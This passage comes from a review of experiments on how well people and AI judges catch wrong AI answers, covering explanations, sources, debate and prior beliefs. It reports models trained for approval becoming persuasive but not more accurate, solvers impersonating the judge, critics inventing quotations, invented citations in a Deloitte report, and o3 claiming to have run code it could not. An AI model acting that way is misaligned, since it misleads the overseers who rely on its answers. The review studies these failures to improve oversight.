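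which gives w = 0.4. Arguments on both sides would therefore produce more correct judgments only if the AI were wrong more than 40 percent of the time. This assumes that people would behave the same way at other error rates and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold drops to 18 percent, and two arguments would have been the better choice for GPT-3.5.

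The method works only if the false side is harder to argue, and sometimes it wasn't. Some participants believed a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins. The argument against the claim included his correct rank, fifth, while the argument for it only repeated the claim and attributed it to Wikipedia.

In 27 percent of their written reasons, people said both arguments reached the same conclusion. GPT-3.5 had sometimes failed to defend its assigned side, which revealed the answer to readers. A more capable model may fail this way less often. Unlike in a debate, the two arguments also did not respond to each other.

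### Sources that few people open

Chatbots now often add explanations and links to their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the two in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant used replies from a fictional AI system called Theta to answer eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but nobody told the participants this.

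The answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, three web links, both, or neither. The links came from Perplexity and led to real, mostly accurate pages, even when Theta's answer was wrong.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

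When Theta gave only an answer, people accepted more of the wrong answers than the right ones, so a participant's rejection was evidence that the answer was right. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer correctly, so the wrong answers tended to be more plausible. This choice probably makes people look worse at judging answers than they usually are, but all four rows of the table used the same questions, so the rows can still be compared.

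Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants rated how well each reply justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and explanations for right and wrong answers both averaged 5.5. Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions that might have exposed errors. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65 percent of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28 percent when it included one.

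Sources helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened at least one were right 37 percent of the time and accepted the wrong answer the other 63 percent, while people who opened none were right 24 percent of the time. Those who clicked may have been more careful or suspicious to begin with.

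These links were a favourable case because they usually led to evidence against the wrong answers. Some participants also wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Links to poor pages, or an invented book by Ellery that the reader did not look up, would also make an answer seem more credible but would not correct the error.

### Contradictions that people can see

Kim and colleagues also looked at whether people noticed when an explanation contradicted itself. One reply included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 70 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent when it didn't, so contradictions reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

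Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planned the contradictions. Those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways, so the contradictions may not account for the whole difference. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often one would lead people to reject a correct answer.

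The contradictions may also have been unusually easy to find. Kim and colleagues produced the wrong replies by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and its replies sometimes supported that answer while still giving the true figures. A model that had also learned the wrong populations would have given a consistent explanation, like the model in Cohen and colleagues' experiment that described a cube when asked about an octahedron.

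In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people question ChatGPT freely. People ended up agreeing with 9 of ChatGPT's 13 wrong first answers. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking the model to explain why it might be wrong, and had people try the same questions again. People gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases.

Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, although a model can repeat an error every time. Questioning worked better when it exposed an inconsistency in ChatGPT's answers. One participant, who was asking whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded, noticed that ChatGPT had changed the car's date from 2008 to 2006. The participant found the right answer after three more rounds of questions about the individual facts.

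### Two ways to count misplaced trust

Some people in these experiments could check an answer by opening a link or working out a percentage. To study people who could not do this, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 125 high school graduates for *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed the participants mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but most could not have solved the problems.

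Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's full reasoning, the third a summary of that reasoning, the fourth an explanation that another model had written to support the answer, and the fifth arguments for and against the answer.

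The last column of the table is what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
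| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Which group did worst depends on the measure. People who saw a supporting explanation accepted the most wrong answers, but false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. Suppose each group judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The explanation group accepts 58 wrong answers and 74 right ones, so 58 of its 132 accepted answers are wrong, or 44 percent. The answer-only group accepts 54 wrong answers and 60 right ones, so 54 of its 114 accepted answers are wrong, or 47 percent. The explanation group accepts 4 more wrong answers but also 14 more right ones, so a smaller share of the answers it accepts are wrong.

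False trust indicates how far to rely on an answer that a person has already accepted, but it also depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. If only one answer in ten were wrong, false trust would be about 9 percent with the answer alone and 8 percent with a supporting explanation. The share of wrong answers accepted does not depend on the initial error rate in the same way, so it is the better measure of how well people catch errors.

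Palod and colleagues found that people who saw only the answer accepted right answers 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. That gap was 21 points when people also saw either the full reasoning or arguments for and against the answer. The full reasoning made people accept many more right answers and hardly changed how many wrong ones they accepted. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

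All of these differences are uncertain because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, and the difference between 54 and 47 percent could easily be due to chance. The high error rate also favoured showing both sides. By the calculation used for Si and colleagues' experiment, arguments for and against would produce more correct judgments than a supporting explanation only if at least 36 percent of the answers were wrong. This threshold is close to the 40 percent in the earlier study, although the models and questions differed.

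### Knowing the subject

An overseer who knows more should be harder to fool, and some results fit this. Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar each problem was. When participants said they knew the answer at once, they judged the AI's answer correctly 80 percent of the time when shown the answer alone, and 62 percent of the time when also shown arguments for and against it. They could compare the AI's answer with their own, and the arguments may only have confused them. When participants said they could not solve the problem, they were right 47 percent of the time with the answer alone and 57 percent with the arguments. These subgroups were small, and participants rated their own knowledge.

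In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared how well people with different levels of education judged Chinese news claims and rumours unaided, with a search engine, with GPT-4o, or with both. The table gives their accuracy on 70 claims from before GPT-4o's knowledge cut-off. GPT-4o by itself was right on 78 percent of these claims.

| Level of education | Alone | With search | With GPT-4o | With both |
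|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 58.3% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 81.0% |
| Middle school | 65.7% | 76.3% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| Undergraduate | 71.7% | 82.3% | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| Master's student | 73.0% | 85.7% | 85.0% | 87.7% |

The least educated group gained the most from GPT-4o but ended up only about one point more accurate than the model, roughly what they would have scored by copying its answers. The master's students were seven points more accurate than the model, so they must have corrected it more often than they wrongly overruled it. On claims from after the cut-off, GPT-4o was right 71 percent of the time. With its help, the least educated group reached 74 percent and the master's students 83 percent.

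These results suggest that people with more education used the model more selectively, but they don't prove it. Guo and colleagues report accuracy over all the claims and do not separate out the claims GPT-4o got wrong. They divided the 12 people at each level of education among the four conditions, so each figure in the table comes from only about three people.

### Experts checking answers about their own work

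A scientific paper's author is among the people best placed to judge an answer about it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers to write questions about three of their own papers. A system built on Mixtral, a small, older model, answered the questions, and the experts then said aloud what they thought of each answer.

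The experts were good at noticing when the system's answers misrepresented their work. All ten found misinterpretations, and eight noticed that an answer had missed the main point of a paper. One expert asked what a diffractive optic is, and the system's answer was that it works by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The expert saw at once that this left out diffraction, the principle the device is named after, though the answer might sound knowledgeable to a general reader.

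The experts mostly missed invented references, and only one checked the citations without being asked. Martin-Boyle and colleagues then gave them a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors. By the study's count, one expert had noticed invented citation details before using the checklist, and eight did so with it. The checklist helped by showing the experts where to look, not by adding to their knowledge of the field. They already knew enough to find the errors or could look them up.

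Going through the answers a second time may also have helped, since everyone used the checklist after giving their own comments. The experts found the checklist tiring, so they might not use it for every answer in their daily work. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts had not checked citations earlier because they had little time and did not know that language models often invent them.

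Knowledge of the subject also helped experts notice what an answer left out. In an earlier part of the study, the system described how a team had tested an array of microphones before using it. An expert on the project noticed that the answer omitted the main test, while a language-model developer who read the same answer noted in general terms that it lacked detail and crucial information. Checking an answer claim by claim would miss this kind of omission, because every claim in it can be true.

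### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can inspect code directly, but they don't always do it thoroughly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made automatic tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

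Participants readily identified the visible defects, but a message pointed these out and nobody could move on until the tests passed. A detection rate for these defects would therefore mean little, and Dissanayake and colleagues don't give one. Participants found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent).

| Python experience | People | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
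| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Experience with Python was associated with finding more defects, but experience with AI agents was not. Even the advanced programmers missed more than two in five defects. Detection rates ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

One task was to add up the charges on customers' accounts. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The example that came with the task would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A participant had to think of testing a refund, run the test, recognise that the result was wrong and fix the code.

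Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got through these steps. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, so most of the failures did not come from accepting the code without further checks. In 40 tasks they checked something specific to the requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They did not realise what the evidence meant in five of those 35 tasks. They recognised the problem in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

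Participants were usually confident even when they failed to fix the silent defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair rather than checking more carefully.

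After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 51 percent of silent defects in the second half of the study, up from 28 percent in the first. They were no more likely than before to do extra checking, but their checks were more often useful. Practice may have contributed to the improvement along with the feedback.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had a visible defect, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, users of an AI that is usually right would have few reasons to stay alert.

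### What raters reward

When developers train a model on people's ratings, these errors of judgment can affect how the model behaves. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well answers were justified. Wrong answers with an explanation averaged 5.5 out of 7, while right answers without one averaged 2.6. If a developer used those ratings as a reward, a model would earn far more by adding an explanation than by correcting its answer. Raters who score overall quality might put more weight on accuracy, but only if they can tell which answers are accurate.

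Ratings of helpfulness can also mislead. In Palod and colleagues' study, people shown the supporting explanation called it helpful 83 percent of the time, the highest rate for anything shown, but they also accepted the most wrong answers. People shown the arguments for and against called them helpful 72 percent of the time. People who found the model's full reasoning helpful accepted 87 percent of its answers and judged 56 percent of them correctly. Those who found it unhelpful accepted only 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. Reasoning rated unhelpful tended to come with wrong answers, so in this case a rating of unhelpful was a better guide to whether the answer was right than a rating of helpful.

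Asking raters to score accuracy separately may not solve this. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people score answers from several chatbots on separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and consistency, over three rounds. The evaluators often confused the criteria with one another, and they relied more on the surface of the text as the tasks became denser. The scoring forms also changed between rounds, so the denser tasks may not be the only cause of that shift.

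Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models for human approval, then gave people limited time to judge the models' answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems. They reported that the training, which included no instruction to deceive, made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, and that people accepted more wrong answers. This result is not settled, and the size and frequency of the effect are unknown.

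The clearer evidence since then comes from training runs by Wang and by Kenton and colleagues. In these runs, a model gave the approval instead of a person, and its verdicts became less reliable as training went on. Human raters may notice tricks that those models missed, or fall for others that a model would catch, so these experiments can't show how quickly people's judgment would fail under the same pressure.

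## Judges with prior beliefs in AI debates

People who read one AI's case for a wrong answer often accept it, partly because nobody argues the other side. In a debate, a second AI does argue the other side, but a judge who already holds a false belief may side with whichever debater supports it. Michael and colleagues could not test this because their judges had no strong opinion at the start. They list confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, among the questions their experiment left open. Later studies chose judges for their beliefs, or at least recorded those beliefs before the debate.

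### Mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people and picked 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In each session, the judge gave a first verdict, then took part in either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one. The AIs could cite sources, and the judge could ask questions. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

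| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by seven points. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences between final accuracy under debate and under consultancy. The difference is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy. The difference for sceptics is not significant according to the paper's text (p = 0.2), but a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

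Mainstream judges were easier to mislead. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 40 percent kept it, compared with 61 percent of sceptics. When judges began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the two groups switched about equally often (78 and 72 percent), so the sceptics weren't just harder to persuade in general.

The sceptics were also almost as accurate as the mainstream judges before hearing any arguments. Their general outlook evidently caused few extra errors on these claims, so the study is a weak test of whether debate can correct a false belief. The sessions where the judge's first verdict was wrong are more informative. Debate corrected 62 percent of those verdicts when the judge's confidence was below 40 out of 100, 50 percent when it was moderate, and 33 percent when it was above 70. Consultancy corrected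 42 percent in that last group, though the difference from debate could be due to chance.

### False beliefs about technology

Carro and colleagues used claims about technology, such as the one about supersonic aircraft, that are more relevant to the question because each follows from a broader belief that they also recorded. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words each. Each participant judged only one topic.

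Among 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, with 19 people changing from a wrong answer to a right one and 4 from right to wrong. Among 80 people, consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 but did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The debate group started with unusually low accuracy. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it, and both started near 50 percent. Among all 324 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. Ten points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than sixteen.

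| General belief at the start | People | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 181 | 65% | 70% |
| False | 143 | 28% | 44% |

Debate corrected some judges with false beliefs, but as a group they still ended up wrong more often than right. Random changes of mind would also have raised their accuracy towards 50 percent, but would have lowered the accuracy of judges with true beliefs, which rose. In the original 92, accuracy went from 20.0 to 44.4 percent in the false-belief group and from 61.7 to 70.2 percent in the true-belief group, and neither change was significant by itself.

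Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because these people ended up about as accurate as those who answered the debated question. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so little or nothing may have transferred.

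The researchers wrote the statements without having experts verify them. One statement they score as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A well-informed judge might dispute that, and the study would then record the judge as holding a false belief.

### Panels of judges

If one judge's beliefs are unreliable, a developer could ask several judges. Carro and colleagues sorted their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was correct in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

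Most of this is what voting does to any set of independent judges. If each of three judges is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

If three independent judges are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 35 percent of the time, because voting amplifies whichever tendency the judges already have. With weighted votes, groups ended at 86 percent accuracy when most members began with the true general belief, and at 44 percent when most began with the false one.

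Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent after groups of two to four people chatted for up to ten minutes.

Panels of AI models did worse still when every judge was a copy of the same model. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false beliefs in their instructions. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Without that requirement, an outnumbered copy with the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while an outnumbered copy with the wrong answer corrected it 18 percent of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models from several companies, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58 to 64 percent. The researchers also gave the judges in those panels different invented backgrounds, so they can't say whether the mix of models or the backgrounds helped.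 A benefit from mixing models would fit the earlier finding by Hossain and colleagues that a group of judges is more useful when its members make different mistakes.

### Models as judges

Single model judges have given less consistent results than people. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched their human judges on traits such as age, politics and views on vaccines. After debates, the persona judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3 percent when they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8 percent of the time.

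The personas did not make the model judge like the people it was imitating. In debates, persona judges agreed with their human counterparts 66 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent expected for two judges with these accuracies and unrelated errors. The experiment therefore shows that a persona can improve a model's verdicts, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model with a person's biases would judge.

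Carro and colleagues told model judges to hold a general belief that was true in half of the trials and false in the other half. They also tested the same models without an assigned belief.

| Judge | No assigned belief: before → after debate | Assigned belief: before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
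| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant: GPT-5.2's gain without an assigned belief, and the gains of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with one. When assigned a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent correct, the largest correction, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7 to 5.6 percent. Three small open models got worse without an assigned belief, and the drop was statistically significant for Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72 to 48 percent.

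It is hard to know what the results with assigned beliefs measure. The model was instructed to answer sincerely from the given viewpoint, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the false belief may be following the first instruction without having any belief to revise. When no belief was assigned, the larger models could already answer most questions correctly, so there was little room for debate to help.

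A judge can learn something from a debate only if a debater sees what the judge would miss. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of that model acted as critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

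Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked much less themselves once a critic was present, and treated its objection as testimony to summarise. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pairing. Elasky and colleagues regard the link between the critic's ability and the benefit of debate as a hypothesis, because they compared only five pairings.

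### Rhetoric

A judge with no opinion on the question may still have biases that a debater can exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI debaters argue over who committed the crime in four short detective stories. They then made one side's case more manipulative through four kinds of changes, including padding and jargon, while keeping the story's facts the same. Each of 369 people read one debate, without the story, and named the culprit.

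People chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9 percent of the time when the first speaker's case was altered, and 49.7 percent of the time when the second speaker's was. The average shift towards the altered side is half of that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four kinds of change had a significant effect alone, though all four estimates were in the same direction.

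The researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and moved none away from it. Otherwise, they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore measure manipulation that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and unselected attempts might have less effect. The effect also differed between the two sides. Of the 72 people who judged the original debates, 70.8 percent chose the first speaker's suspect, so altering the first speaker's case did not help it at all.

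Some judges explained their verdicts afterwards. Of the eight who had read an altered debate and said they relied on an inconsistency, two chose the altered side, compared with 119 of the other 188. One would hope for this lower rate from judges who check whether a story is consistent. But if two more of the eight had chosen the altered side, the rate would have been half. Every judge who cited an inconsistency had also read the same story, the one that people found easiest.

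Spotting the manipulation did not make people more accurate. The 88 judges who correctly named the altered side chose it less often than the rest (48 versus 63 percent), but they identified the culprit about as often (52 versus 51 percent). They named the altered side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Nearly half of the judges who read an unaltered debate also reported noticing bias.

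People also found the culprit more often when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first (63 percent of the time) than when that debater spoke second (41 percent). Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. However, the order was fixed within each story. The truthful debater spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may only mean that the stories where the truthful debater spoke first were easier.

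### Knowing which answer the AI prefers

In all of these human experiments, the judge could not know which answer the AI considered right. In practice, an overseer usually sees the AI's answer and knows that the AI is right most of the time, which is itself a prior belief. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) studied people in this position.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, and answered again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. People were right 55 percent of the time before the conversation and 71 percent afterward, significantly below the model's 75 percent.

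Half of the participants had also read an argument from the model for each option before the conversation. They reached 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, but the benefit was not significant overall. Their advantage was clearest on the questions the model had got wrong.

People ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model happened to argue for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together by asking in different ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that these methods would stop working against a model whose false beliefs were consistent with one another, or one that was good at deceiving.

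In the second study, researching questions online did not make people more accurate than the AI. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 such questions. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Those who received only the answer were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for those who also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

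These results contradict a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the chatbot for more than one turn did worse. They suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the chatbot. This strategy helps only when people know things the model doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

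### Why the numbers differ

Some of the disagreement disappears once one allows for how often the AI was right. Judges in Rahman and colleagues' consultancies finished at 60 percent and people in Recchia and colleagues' conversations at 71 percent, as if the second group were better judges. From the published counts, the first group ended up right in 84 percent of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and 37 percent when it argued for the falsehood. The corresponding figures for the second group are 82 and 38 percent. The two groups behaved almost identically, but the consultants were right about half the time and the chatbot three quarters of the time. With consultants right three quarters of the time, the first group would have scored

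0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% = 72%.

Whether debate looks worthwhile also depends on what it is compared with. A debate judge who is right 70 percent of the time does better than people in a consultancy, but worse than someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 75 percent of the time. The judge's verdict is still useful evidence. If the judge is equally accurate whichever side is true, a verdict for the AI's answer raises the probability that it is right from 75 to 88 percent, and a verdict against it lowers the probability to 56 percent. The overseer should usually keep the answer even after a verdict against it, but would know which answers to examine further. Accepting every answer is useless for training because it rewards right and wrong answers alike.

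The experiments also differ in what the debaters know that the judge doesn't. Those with the largest gains let debaters quote from a text hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues summarise *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) as finding that, when judges could see everything, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. They suggest that debate works best when it gives judges information they lack, and less well when it must change a belief they already hold. This would explain why people gained more than the large models, which already knew most of the facts. It does not explain why the small open models got worse, unless they were too weak to follow the arguments.

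The studies also differed in how often confident judges were right. In Carro and colleagues' data, judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges. In the detective study, judges at the top two of seven confidence levels were right less than half the time. This may be because Liu and colleagues chose as the culprit's rival the innocent person whom the story's past readers had most often suspected, so a judge could be confident in the false case because it was more plausible.

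### Debate as a training signal

A weakness in the judge matters more if training teaches debaters to exploit it. Liu and colleagues told their models which style to adopt, so their experiment can't show whether a model would adopt that style without being told to. The early evidence from training was encouraging. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate when debaters, who argued for assigned answers to questions about a text, were trained to win. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, which let them observe what it learned in each role.

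Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge instead of solving the problem. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or a critic, and the judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Adding a critic prevented this. The model trained with a critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between the best accuracy without a critic and the best accuracy when an answer key determined the reward.

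The critic's instructions were to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Their own restriction limits each critique to at most 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

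When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge and no reply. This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues, who found that rebuttals add nothing, but their debaters were untrained and so had not learned to bluff. Kenton and colleagues also found that the reply did not help when the judge had not been weakened.

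Other training runs have gone less well. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate, which was designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. The protocol's guarantees describe what ideal players would do, and ordinary training did not reliably teach the models to play that way.

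Another experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, bears on judges who are wrong and hard to persuade. They used an answer key to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned to accurately classify solutions as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy, for the critic to learn what would persuade it.

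## Cases from use: errors noticed, errors missed and true results that looked wrong

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew which answers were wrong and could count how many of them a judge accepted. Outside the laboratory, people usually learn that an AI's answer was wrong only because somebody noticed. A case report can therefore show that a kind of error happens, and sometimes how someone caught it or why several people missed it, but not how often it happens, because errors that nobody notices are never reported. The account of how an error was noticed usually comes afterwards from the person who noticed it, and may be tidier than what happened.

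### A book that a colleague had never heard of

In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the software it uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. The government published the report in July 2025. It attributed a book to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at Sydney University. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law there, didn't recognise the book. He said he knew at once that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

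This case closely resembles the invented one of Ellery and the lighthouse, except that the false titles were closer to the author's real work. Paoli describes the book as outside Crawford's field. But Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released letters that name two invented books, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, supposedly a study of Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, and *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion*. Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles and a real 2017 book, *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. A reader who knew only that Crawford writes about the rule of law would probably have found both invented titles reassuring.

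If a colleague had written a book about Centrelink, Rudge would almost certainly have heard of it, so the fact that he hadn't was strong evidence that the book didn't exist. The chatbots that denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro had no similar reason to expect that they would have a record of it.

Other errors in the report were harder to catch this way. One reference to an article by Terry Carney gave the right author, journal, year and issue but the wrong title. According to the journalist's questions in the released letters, Deloitte had also cited the article to support a point about software design, when it argued against placing excessive conditions on welfare. Someone who looked up the journal issue would have found an article by Carney and might have stopped checking.

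Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance released. Its staff had given AI tools the full list of sources and the draft citations, and asked the tools to complete the citations in a standard style. Staff then reviewed the output but corrected only some of the errors. They presumably could have compared every finished reference with the list they had supplied, which is a much stronger check than Rudge's and requires no knowledge of welfare law.

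Once the first errors were public, Deloitte had reason to distrust the rest of the report. The journalist had asked about four works, and Deloitte's review found further errors, including some in its summary of a court case. The revised report also omitted an invented quotation attributed to a federal judge. Deloitte maintained that its findings were unaffected. The employment department asked it to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11.

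### A computer that o3 did not have

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model. The model often claimed to have done things it couldn't have done, such as running code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside the chat and copying the results into its answer.

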